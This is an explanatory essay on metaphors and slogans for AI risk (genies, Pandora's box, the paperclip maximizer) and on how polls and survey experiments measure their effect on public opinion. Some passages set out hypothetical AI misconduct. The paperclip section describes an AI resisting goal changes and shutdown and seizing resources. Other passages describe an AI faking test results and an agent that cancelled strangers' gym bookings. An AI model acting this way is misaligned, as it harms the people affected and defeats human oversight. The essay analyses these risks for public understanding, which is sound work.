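# Framings and slogans used to explain AI risk to the public: their history and their measured effects

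## What a framing is and how its effect is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems will cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or as a side effect of ordinary use. It ranges from present harms, which AI does now or may do soon (job loss, bias, misinformation, harm to children), to existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Few people can inspect an AI system for themselves, so researchers, companies and campaigners have used comparisons and catchphrases to explain or dismiss these dangers. They have likened AI to a genie, a new species, a nuclear weapon and a plain tool. Surveys and experiments can test whether such language changes what the public thinks, though some study designs are far better suited to this than others.

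Many of the graver warnings start from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. This can happen because developers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They score a system's outputs and adjust it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training strengthens whatever scores well, but the score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. For example, a video service that trains its recommendation system on minutes watched may promote outrage because it keeps people watching, even though nobody at the company asked for that.

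Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The usual argument for existential risk is that such a system might be misaligned and able to out-plan people in every field, so they might not manage to correct it or switch it off as they can a bad recommendation system. Sceptics doubt that anyone will build such a system soon, or that it would behave as the argument supposes. Some also object that talk of existential risk lowers concern about present harms. Experiments can test this claim, which is called the distraction hypothesis.

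A framing is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some of its features and leaves others out. "AI may take your job" and "AI may find your tumour" can both be true of the same technology. In a review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat it as a natural and unavoidable part of communication. Even dictionary-style definitions can also frame an issue. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that, of several definitions of AI that researchers tried out, the two most effective made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as sentient.

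A metaphor, which describes one thing as if it were another, is one way to frame an issue. An analogy is similar, but it is a comparison that people use to explain or predict. Many framings use neither. For example, a speaker can frame AI as a jobs issue simply by talking about jobs. A slogan is a short, fixed wording meant for repetition, such as "pause AI". Unlike a framing, it can't be reworded without becoming a different slogan.

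### What a metaphor can do in law

*AI is Like…*, by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 comparisons for AI and the policies each tends to suggest. If lawmakers think of AI as a product, product safety law seems to fit, and they tend to overlook dangers that arise during development, before there is a product to sell. If they think of it as a weapon, they consider proliferation and the laws of war, and if they think of it as a substitute for labour, they consider retraining and compensation.

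The stakes of a framing are clearest in court, because judges often decide new cases by comparing them to old ones. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot makes a false and damaging statement about someone and the court likens it to a search engine, the company may get some of that protection. If the court instead decides that the chatbot composes its own content, the company is responsible for the falsehood, and chatbots become a much less profitable business. Copyright suits against the makers of image generators also depend on which comparison the court accepts. The plaintiffs call the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work, while defenders compare them to an art inspector who measures every painting without keeping any.

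Still, these case histories can't show what would have happened with a different metaphor. Lawyers also choose the comparison that suits their client, so a metaphor may reflect someone's interests as much as it causes the outcome. The Institute for Law & AI review describes only one experiment, from 2011, which found a real but limited effect. People who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, and people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures, though most of the virus group still favoured law and order. A framing that succeeds on one issue may also be less effective on another. Campaigners who emphasised the gruesome injuries caused by blinding lasers and landmines helped to get those weapons banned, but had less success with the same approach to "killer robots".

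### Four kinds of evidence

A poll is the right way to find out how many people hold a view and, if the pollster repeats the question word for word, whether that number is changing. It cannot show why people hold the view or why the number changed. If worry about AI rises in a year that brought a frightening film, an open letter and a wave of layoffs, the poll cannot show how much each contributed. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) also warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters word and order the questions, whom they reach and when.

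A survey experiment tests whether a message changes people's answers. The researcher randomly splits the sample, gives one group the message, and gives the control group no message or a neutral one. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, so the researcher can attribute a large enough difference in their answers to the message.

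How large is large enough? Take an invented case. A thousand people read a message about AI risk and another thousand read nothing. Afterwards 54% of the message group and 50% of the control group back a new safety rule. It looks as if the message won over 4 people in every 100. But two groups of this size would differ a little even if neither had read anything. The standard error, the usual measure of that chance variation, is here

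√(0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about −0.4 to 8.4 points. Zero lies inside it. Perhaps the message did nothing, perhaps it moved 8 people in 100, and this test cannot tell which. That makes it inconclusive, which is different from having shown that the message does not work. Precision is expensive, too: to halve the standard error takes four times as many people. With 4,000 in each group, the same 4-point gap would come with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.2, and the researcher could report an effect.

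Campaigners usually want to know whether one framing persuades better than another, which is harder to establish. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed many meta-analyses of such choices and found a typical correlation of about 0.10 between the choice of version and how well the message persuaded. On a yes-or-no question, that would be something like 55% against 45%, a useful gain for a campaign. But the prediction intervals, the ranges in which the effect in a new case should fall, included both positive and negative values, so the version that does better on average may well do worse in the next case.

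Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, is a market research method that the organisation Seismic has used on messages about AI. Respondents see a small set of items, typically three to five, and pick the best and the worst. They repeat this with new sets, and a statistical model turns the picks into a ranking. MaxDiff forces people to choose between items, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important. But its scores are purely relative. Orme (2009) points out in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual-Response* that respondents cannot say that all of the items matter, or that none do, so the top-ranked message could still be weak. Researchers can address this with "anchored" versions, which add a question about whether each item meets some absolute standard.

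A second weakness is that people's choices have no consequences for them. Schramm and Lichters (2024), in *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, asked 448 people to choose among video games. Some knew that a choice they made in the MaxDiff might decide which game they would win; for the rest, the exercise was hypothetical. Each person's answers were then tested against later choices that carried a possible prize. They correctly predicted 64 to 66% of those choices in the first group and 46 to 50% in the second. People who pick the "most compelling" warning about AI are choosing under the same conditions as the second group.

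In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to rate a message while they hear it. Engagious, a research firm, has run such sessions on AI. The ratings are averaged and plotted over the course of the speech, so the researcher can see which phrases people liked and where their approval fell. None of the other methods gives that detail. But a focus group is too small to represent a country well, and the dial records only people's approval of the words as they hear them. Without a control group, the researcher can't tell whether the message changed anyone's opinion.

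Dial tests and MaxDiff therefore both rely on the assumption that the messages people rate as persuasive are the ones that persuade. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* recounts a dispute among researchers over this assumption. Several studies have found that people who rate a message highly also tend to change their views more. Critics reply that this finding is about differences between people, and that a message with a higher average rating than another might still change fewer minds. In a randomised study of anti-vaping ads, however, the ads that people rated as more persuasive at the outset did leave them less open to vaping much later. It is unknown whether this also holds for warnings about AI.

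### Concern, credibility, policy support and salience

Tests also differ in what they measure, and reports of them often fail to distinguish four outcomes. Concern is worry about a danger. Perceived credibility is how believable people find a message or its messenger. Policy support is agreement with a particular measure, such as a licensing law. Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, and is the outcome closest to action, such as voting or writing to a legislator. A message can succeed on one of these and fail on the rest. Dreksler and colleagues point out that what people think about AI differs from what they feel, and that neither translates directly into what they do. The vast majority of the about 1,800 survey questions on AI in their database are about what people think.

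Belief in AI risk and concern about AI differed in a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities. The survey found that 22% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. Noah Wilson cites both figures in *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay that calls for a mass movement on AI safety, and infers that people have not grasped what they say they believe. That may be right, but people may also answer a survey question about the next half-century without having a settled belief.

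Credibility is also an imperfect guide to policy support. Respondents in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. But these perceptions, together with political ideology, explained support for federal funding less well for AI science than for climate science or science in general. An advocate who damages AI researchers' reputation therefore does not necessarily reduce their funding.

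### A weak test and a stronger one

Wilson also ran a pilot study, but its design cannot support its impressive result. The participants were 100 people in the United States, 20 of them friends and relatives and 80 strangers recruited through the paid-survey site Prolific. Each read one of four short texts. One reported that experts were worried, one explained how AI systems take goals literally, one offered an analogy for superintelligence, and one told a story about gradual loss of control. Respondents then said whether the reading had made them "less concerned" about catastrophic risks from AI, made "no change", or made them slightly, moderately or much more concerned. The exercise took three minutes on average. Wilson found that 79% were more concerned and 81% had become more supportive of federal regulation, and concluded that public opinion on AI risk is "highly tractable".

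The study had no control group, so there is no baseline to compare with the 79%. The scale ran from −1 to 3, with three steps for more concern and only one for less. Wilson's friends and the strangers paid to read a warning could both guess which answer would please. The comparison between the four texts is more reliable because readers were assigned at random, but each text had only 25 readers. The loss-of-control story scored 1.88 and the explanation of literal goals 1.24. Wilson's significance test gave p = 0.18 across the four texts, so chance could easily have produced differences of that size.

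The wording of the question adds further error. The effect of a text on a person is the difference between their attitude after reading it and the attitude they would have had without reading it, and nobody can observe both in the same person. Asking "has this made you more concerned?" requires respondents to estimate that difference themselves. Graham and Coppock show in *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021) that many answer an easier question instead and report their present opinion. Someone who was already worried about AI ticks "more concerned" because it is the closest available answer to "I am worried".

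Graham and Coppock's clearest example comes from American politics. They told respondents that Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator, faced an accusation of sexual harassment. 87% of Democrats said that this made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said that it made no difference. An experiment with a control group that never saw the accusation showed the opposite pattern. The accusation changed Democrats' support by only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered Republicans' support by two points. Across 20 such comparisons, people's answers about how their views had changed gave the wrong direction of the effect 12 times, according to the *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*.

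Graham and Coppock suggest asking respondents separately what their attitude is now and what it would have been without the news. This "counterfactual" format is imperfect, but it got the direction wrong only 3 times in 20, and it tends to shrink the reported change. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a test about a new COVID variant in which 39% of respondents came out as more concerned when asked about change, compared with 17% in the counterfactual format. No one has checked whether Wilson's figure is inflated to a similar degree, but if it is, most of it would disappear.

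A May 2024 survey experiment on AI, funded by Georgia State University, included a control group, which the pilot had lacked. About 3,000 Americans from an online panel first read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group then went straight to the questions. A second group first read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education, and a third read a matching article on the risks. The researchers compared the groups' answers on seven-point scales instead of asking people whether they had changed their minds. The article on benefits raised expectations of AI's impact by 0.40 points, and the article on risks lowered them by 0.80. The article on risks also reduced support for further development by about two-thirds of a point and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. The article on benefits had no detectable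 effect on support for regulation.

A fifth of a point is a much smaller effect than "81% became more supportive" suggests. The texts and samples differ, so the two results do not measure the same thing, but the smaller one is the better guide to how much a single article can change policy views. The experiment that produced it also has flaws. Each article combined many arguments, so it is impossible to tell which of them had an effect. The researchers also removed anyone who spent under 30 seconds on an article. They could not apply this filter to the control group, which had no article, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read. Participants also answered right after reading and saw no opposing message.

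Shorter messages seem to have less effect. The earlier experiment *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* compared a one-sentence "social progress" framing, in which AI improves lives, with a one-sentence "Pandora's box" framing, in which it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the social progress sentence, 55% after the Pandora's box sentence and 58% with neither. Pictures, including menacing film robots, made no difference.

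### American opinion in late 2026

Any new message about AI now meets a public that is already wary. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys, all with probability samples, meaning that the pollsters selected people at random. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and gave a startling reason. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth; the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample and got 3%. (Random assignment can still make a comparison between groups on an opt-in panel informative. It does nothing for the overall percentages.)

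The answer options greatly affect how positive people appear to be about AI. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did; 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Gallup also offered a middle answer and found 9% on the positive side. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34% said more good and 55% more harm. A headline could therefore say that a third of Americans are positive about AI, or that fewer than one in ten are, and be based on a sound survey either way. The negative share was larger in all five surveys, but the ratio varied from nearly six to one in Pew's to about three to two in Quinnipiac's.

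The gap between concern and excitement has also widened. In 2021, Pew found a ratio of about two to one, although the question then used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition. Concern is common in both parties, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited in 2026.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk, which is fair if "risk" means any chance at all. Quinnipiac did not ask how likely people thought the threat was, or whether it worried them more than everyday problems such as rent, so the poll measured concern but not salience. Because concern is already this widespread, a message that only makes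 Americans uneasy about AI has few people left to persuade.

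## The genie that grants wishes too literally

The comparison between computers and wish-granting magic is almost as old as AI research. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener used it to argue against a belief of the time that people will always be able to control the machines they make, because nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. Wiener pointed to a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

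Such a machine may also act faster than anyone can follow, and Wiener used stories to explain the danger. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot stop it and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple use a talisman to wish for £200. A man from their son's factory then tells them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company is offering them £200 in sympathy. In Wiener's own example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt making bottles that won't sell, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

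Wiener warned that if people start a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want. The danger he described requires both a mistaken purpose and nobody able to step in. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he repeated that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He added that people usually get what they want by checking partial results and changing course, which they cannot do with a machine that shows them nothing until the end. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree.

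In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) put the claim more exactly. Suppose a system optimises a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, they may hate the result. Wiener's factory is an example with two variables, bottles and cash, where the objective includes only bottles. Any money left in the bank could have been used to make more bottles, so the plan with the highest score spends all of it. This happens often rather than always because the damage depends on a trade-off. If bottles cost nothing to make, leaving cash out of the objective would do no harm.

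Russell compared this to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. He used Midas and the apprentice again seven years later in the first of his BBC Reith Lectures, according to Tomorrow's Company's *Guilty* (2021). In a version from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, someone who has forgotten to buy meat asks a household robot for a high-protein dinner, and the robot cooks the cat.

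### One wish, step by step

The most detailed version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device with a tiny time machine inside. The user describes a result, and the worse events match that description, the more likely the pump is to reset time and let them run again. If it resets 99% of the time when a fair coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the user will see 99 tails for every head. In general, the new probability of an outcome is proportional to

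(its ordinary probability) × (the probability that the pump lets it stand).

Now a wheelchair user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user holds up her photograph for its scanners to match, and sets it to favour outcomes that take her farther from the centre of the building. Yudkowsky gives no figures for what follows, but invented ones show how it works. Say there is a 10% chance that a neighbour will carry her out, to a spot 20 metres from the centre, and a 0.1% chance that the gas main will explode and throw her body 200 metres. The pump lets a 20-metre outcome stand one time in a million and a 200-metre outcome one time in a hundred. The products are

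rescue: 0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.0000001
explosion: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

The explosion used to be 100 times less likely than the rescue and is now 100 times more likely. The user wanted the mother to live but asked only for her to be farther away, so the pump has worked correctly.

If the user rules out explosions, his mother falls from an upper window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a "Regret Button" and avoids futures in which the user presses it, but a burning beam kills him before he can reach it. Each repair covers only one of the user's countless judgements, such as whether burns are worse than terror, or whether saving his mother justifies the family dog's death. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

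That is too strong for ordinary wishes. The explosion wins because the pump favours greater distance without limit. If the user had asked only for the mother to be at least 20 metres away, both outcomes would count equally and the rescue would remain 100 times as likely as the explosion. A modest target doesn't help, though, when all the likely ways of meeting it are bad. The pump is also close to all-powerful, and Yudkowsky agrees that weak or unintelligent genies are a separate case. The fable has lasted despite these limits, and the YouTube channel Rational Animations turned it into a film, *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023).

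The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "genie" a technical meaning in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his terms, as summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue goals that may be long-range. A genie in this sense need not take commands literally. Bostrom would prefer one that tried to obey its user's intentions, and suggests that it could describe its planned actions before taking them. The guide argues that such a preview may not help, because a plan for the future is too big to describe in full, and a genie that has unknowingly misjudged its user's values won't know which details to mention.

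### Genies that get out

Wiener's list of cautionary tales also included the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, which does not really belong there because that genie grants no wishes. The fisherman breaks the seal on a jar, and the genie inside, embittered by centuries of waiting, announces that he will kill him. The fisherman's mistake was to open the jar, and no choice of words would have made that safe. Pandora makes the same mistake when she opens a box and lets evils into the world. Elon Musk used a similar image at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, when he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon" and likened developers to the man in such stories who feels sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it.

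These stories differ in what happens after the release. Nobody can put the evils back in Pandora's box, while the demon is dangerous because the summoner can't control it. The fisherman gets his genie back into the jar by asking how anyone so large could have fitted inside. The genie climbs in to show him, and the fisherman shuts the lid. Whether an AI release can be undone depends on how the company releases the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can normally withdraw it.

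Each story also suggests a different remedy. People who think of AI as Midas's wish have reason to want better ways of telling machines what to do, and they can support further development while others work on that. Those who think of it as a demon have reason to oppose building it at all, since better instructions wouldn't help. An AI company's safety team can therefore tell the Midas story comfortably, while the demon story implies that their employer should stop. "The genie is out of the bottle" can even serve as an argument against regulation, since it suggests that it is too late to choose. Wiener's handle suggests another remedy, which is to keep the power to interrupt the machine.

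The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan give the old tales a more political reading. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (September 2026), they treat them as warnings about hubris, and above all about kings, generals and executives who make wishes on behalf of other people. On this reading, it matters who makes the wish as well as how carefully they word it. They also point out that laws, unions, standards and courts eventually shaped earlier technologies, usually after much preventable damage.

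Critics often reject all these stories together. An introduction to an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker lists Pandora and the Sorcerer's Apprentice alongside Frankenstein and the Y2K bug as tales that appeal to technophobes. Pinker himself objects that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That is a fair objection to stories about a demon with its own ambitions, but it doesn't apply to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a broom with no ambitions floods the house.

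### Do programs take wishes?

The genie comparison assumes that a computer can take orders in plain language, which programs could not do for most of the history of computing. *Using computers to find a cure*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, makes this objection by joking that anyone who typed "cure cancer" at a command line would get an error message. A realistic attempt would start with a simplified model of human cells. The programmer would define a score, such as the fraction of cancer cells disrupted multiplied by the fraction of healthy cells left unharmed, and an optimisation program would search for chemicals that scored well. A poison that destroyed every cell would score 1 × 0 = 0. The program would be given only the model and the score, so there would be no wish for it to interpret too literally.

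This objection works well against the image of the genie but less well against the claim the image illustrates. Yudkowsky's pump doesn't take instructions in English either, and it goes wrong because its formal target is badly chosen. A drug could likewise score perfectly in the cell model and still damage an organ that the model leaves out, which is an example of Russell's unconstrained variable. The essay is more persuasive about scope. When a program searches a model and hands its answer to a chemist, the chemist has time to check it, so the program does not meet Wiener's second condition for disaster.

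With language models, people can now type a wish in plain English, and the system usually responds to what they meant. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, took this as evidence against MIRI, whose researchers had expected it to be hard to write down a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett pointed to OpenAI's GPT-4, which followed the intended meaning of instructions and gave reasonable answers to moral questions, so people could ask it which outcomes were good. As late as 2017, Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, had called Disney's version of the enchanted broom "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail so dramatically at filling a cauldron.

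MIRI's side replies that a system can understand an intention without having any motive to serve it. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the wishes essay, insisting that it was about how much people would have to get a superintelligence to want and had never been about what one could understand. A MIRI research agenda illustrates the difference with contraception. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up birth control, because they feel no obligation to the process that made them.

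Barnett accepts the distinction and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He objects that MIRI used to present both halves of the problem as hard, and that one of them now looks easier. He seems to be right about that, and today's much stronger models are better evidence for it than GPT-4 was. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language this well so early. But good behaviour in ordinary use is limited evidence about what a far more capable system would do when its goals conflict with its user's wishes.

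AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have provided new examples for the genie story. Schneier and Raghavan describe one that got its user into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what the person meant. They also say that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request, which is hard to believe of the best models in 2026. Such a model could surely explain why the other gym members might object. If the agent knew this and cancelled their reservations anyway, better comprehension would not have helped them. The coefficient is useful partly because it counts the cancellations whether or not the agent understood the request. But the genie story may be losing credibility with the public, since people whose chatbot understands their jokes have little reason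 to expect it to misunderstand a wish.

### Two American studies from 2020

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports the main test of this kind of language. The research firm NORC surveyed 1,936 American adults from its AmeriSpeak panel between 17 and 27 March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four text conditions and, separately, to one of four picture conditions. The "social progress" text reported that some people say AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". The "Pandora's box" text reported that some people say it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both texts and a fourth read neither. The pictures showed Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly-looking household robots, or the murderous machines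 from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, and a fourth group saw no pictures.

Respondents then rated their support for developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the answers on a ban and averaged all three into one score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support), so their analysis cannot show whether a text affected support for a ban and support for funding differently.

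| Text | Average support for AI (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the gap of 0.18 between the social progress and Pandora's box texts was statistically significant. Support was 0.09 lower with the Pandora's box sentence than with no text. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.03, so the sentence may have had a small effect or none.

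The pictures affected support only in combination with the texts. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the Pandora's box sentence and saw the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read about social progress and saw the voice assistants. The researchers suggest that a picture and a text with the same message reinforce each other. That is plausible, but these are the most extreme of 16 groups, each with only about 120 people, so some of the difference is probably due to chance.

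The researchers also use "Pandora's box" as the name for a type of message. Their sentence is a general warning about harms ranging from disrupted lives to the end of humanity. It does not mention a box or a release, or suggest that anything is irreversible, so it reveals little about the force of the metaphor itself.

The same survey asked people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the answers into categories, with some answers fitting more than one. General remarks about technology, most often "robots", made up 48% of answers. Another 13% fitted the Pandora's box frame, 11% mentioned science fiction and 9% fitted the social progress frame. In news coverage from those months, social progress was more common than Pandora's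 box, appearing in 55% of coverage compared with 33%. Only 56 of the 1,936 people surveyed mentioned AI taking over or destroying humanity, compared with 39 who mentioned surveillance and 38 who mentioned lost jobs. Genies and misunderstood wishes do not appear among the common answers.

People who volunteered a Pandora's box answer supported AI less than otherwise similar people, by 0.26 points on the same scale, and those who volunteered a social progress answer supported it more, by 0.39. This is a correlation, and people who already disliked AI may have given a gloomy description for that reason. People who watched science fiction were no more likely to give either kind of answer, while those who followed technology news were more likely to give each. When Brewer and colleagues re-interviewed 1,205 of the respondents in September and October 2020, those who followed technology news had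 become more favourable to AI than those who did not.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than two years after the last of these interviews. Most respondents knew AI from voice assistants and films, and Americans have since become warier of it. Neither study tested a message about instructions taken too literally. Wilson's pilot came closest, but too few people read its text on literal goals to support a conclusion.

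## The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI that turns the Earth, and then much of space, into paperclips because it values nothing else. The story has two versions, each involving a different mistake. In one, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it obeys literally, like the genie in stories about wishes. In the other, developers try to train an AI to do something worthwhile, but the training leaves it with a worthless goal they never chose. "Paperclips" here stands for whatever that goal turns out to be.

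### Who used it first

The earliest recorded use is in an email Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. He mentioned hostile AIs with "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", and added that this seems stupid to people only because of their moral sense. Four and a half months later, Bostrom (2003) presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* at a conference in Baden-Baden. He imagined a "well-meaning team of programmers" who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, so that it converts first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

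Yudkowsky's email predates Bostrom's paper, but that doesn't settle who had the idea. Academics usually finish conference papers months in advance, and Bostrom cited Yudkowsky on two other points while crediting nobody for the paperclips. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky claimed the example as his own ("As far as I know, it's me") but allowed that it might be Bostrom's. Five years later he offered $200 for a still earlier message he remembered writing, apparently without success. An old version of the *Paperclip maximizer* entry on LessWrong's wiki credited Bostrom, a later one credited conversations between the two, and a further revision credited Yudkowsky's email.

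### Where the factory owner came from

Neither 2003 text mentions a factory owner, but the 2014 book *Superintelligence* comes closer, with an AI "designed to manage production in a factory" whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Popular retellings are mostly similar. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre for existential risk, a machine is "programmed with the seemingly harmless" goal of getting paperclips. In Know Your Meme's *Paperclip Maximizer* entry, someone designed the AI for that sole purpose. But in *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, an Economist article reposted by Innovation Toronto, the AI simply "decides to amass as many paperclips as possible". These few retellings can't show how common each version is, but none of them mentions training that goes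 wrong.

Yudkowsky complained to Harris that the story had become distorted as people passed it on. He said that the first AI with general intelligence will come from a research lab that is trying to build one, rather than arise by accident, and that nobody at Google would be foolish enough to order an AI to make paperclips. He thinks the hard part is getting any particular goal into an AI and keeping it there. LessWrong's editors have since renamed the site's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. The squiggles are tiny molecular shapes, not a product that a factory owner would order.

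It is less clear whether the factory version is a distortion. The email of March 2003 doesn't explain how the AI got its goal, and Bostrom's programmers could have made either kind of mistake. The main evidence for the original meaning is Yudkowsky's own recollection many years later. It seems safer to treat the two versions as different examples with different lessons.

The two versions need different fixes. Suppose a company wants an AI that eliminates cancer. In the factory version, the danger lies in the request, since an AI could eliminate cancer by killing everyone who might get it, an example given on LessWrong. The company needs a better request, or an AI that works out what the company meant. In the training version, the company could write a perfect request and still fail, because training rewards behaviour and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. An AI that wants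 to cure patients and one that wants good test results may be impossible to tell apart until the second gets the chance to fake the results. The company would then need a way to find out which goal its training had produced before it gave the system any power.

Researchers call a badly specified request an outer alignment failure and training that produces an unintended goal an inner alignment failure. Someone who knows only the version with the factory manager could reasonably conclude that chatbots have solved the problem, because today's models understand that the manager does not want the planet turned into paperclips.

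### The two ideas behind the story

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the two ideas that the example illustrates. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, a final goal being one that it pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and doesn't include wisdom or kindness. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would act on, because a system might plan very well without grasping them. The thesis is about what is possible and doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximizer.

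Yudkowsky defends the thesis by imagining a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would get very good at making paperclips, and they would keep growing food and doing science, because a starving or ignorant civilisation would make fewer. An AI that valued paperclips for their own sake could follow the same plans, so it would not have to be stupid or defective. The example is a good answer to the view that only a poor mind would plan for a pointless end. It gives less support to the claim that a mind could have paperclips as its only motive, because the people in it make paperclips for the reward.

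The second idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. One of Bostrom's imaginary AIs counts the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another calculates the digits of pi. Neither has survival or wealth as a final goal, but each will get further if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and acquires more computers.

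Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the AI's score as the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts. Given two actions, the AI always prefers the one it expects to lead to the higher score.

| Step | What the step depends on |
|---|---|
| The AI comes to value only paperclips. | A bad order, or training that misfired |
| It becomes far more intelligent than people and still values only paperclips. | Orthogonality |
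| It resists a change of goal, because an AI with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. | Instrumental convergence |
| It improves its own abilities and keeps people from switching it off. | Instrumental convergence |
| It takes the matter and energy that people need to live. | Instrumental convergence, plus a goal in which people count for nothing |
| Nobody manages to stop it. | An assumption about its power |

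Neither thesis supports the first step or the last, so a reader can accept both theses and still doubt the ending. Bostrom's 2003 paper argues separately for the last step, on the grounds that the first superintelligence might have no rivals. The 2012 paper adds that an agent may have no reason to acquire more resources if it lacks the technology to do so efficiently, or if competitors of similar power already hold those resources.

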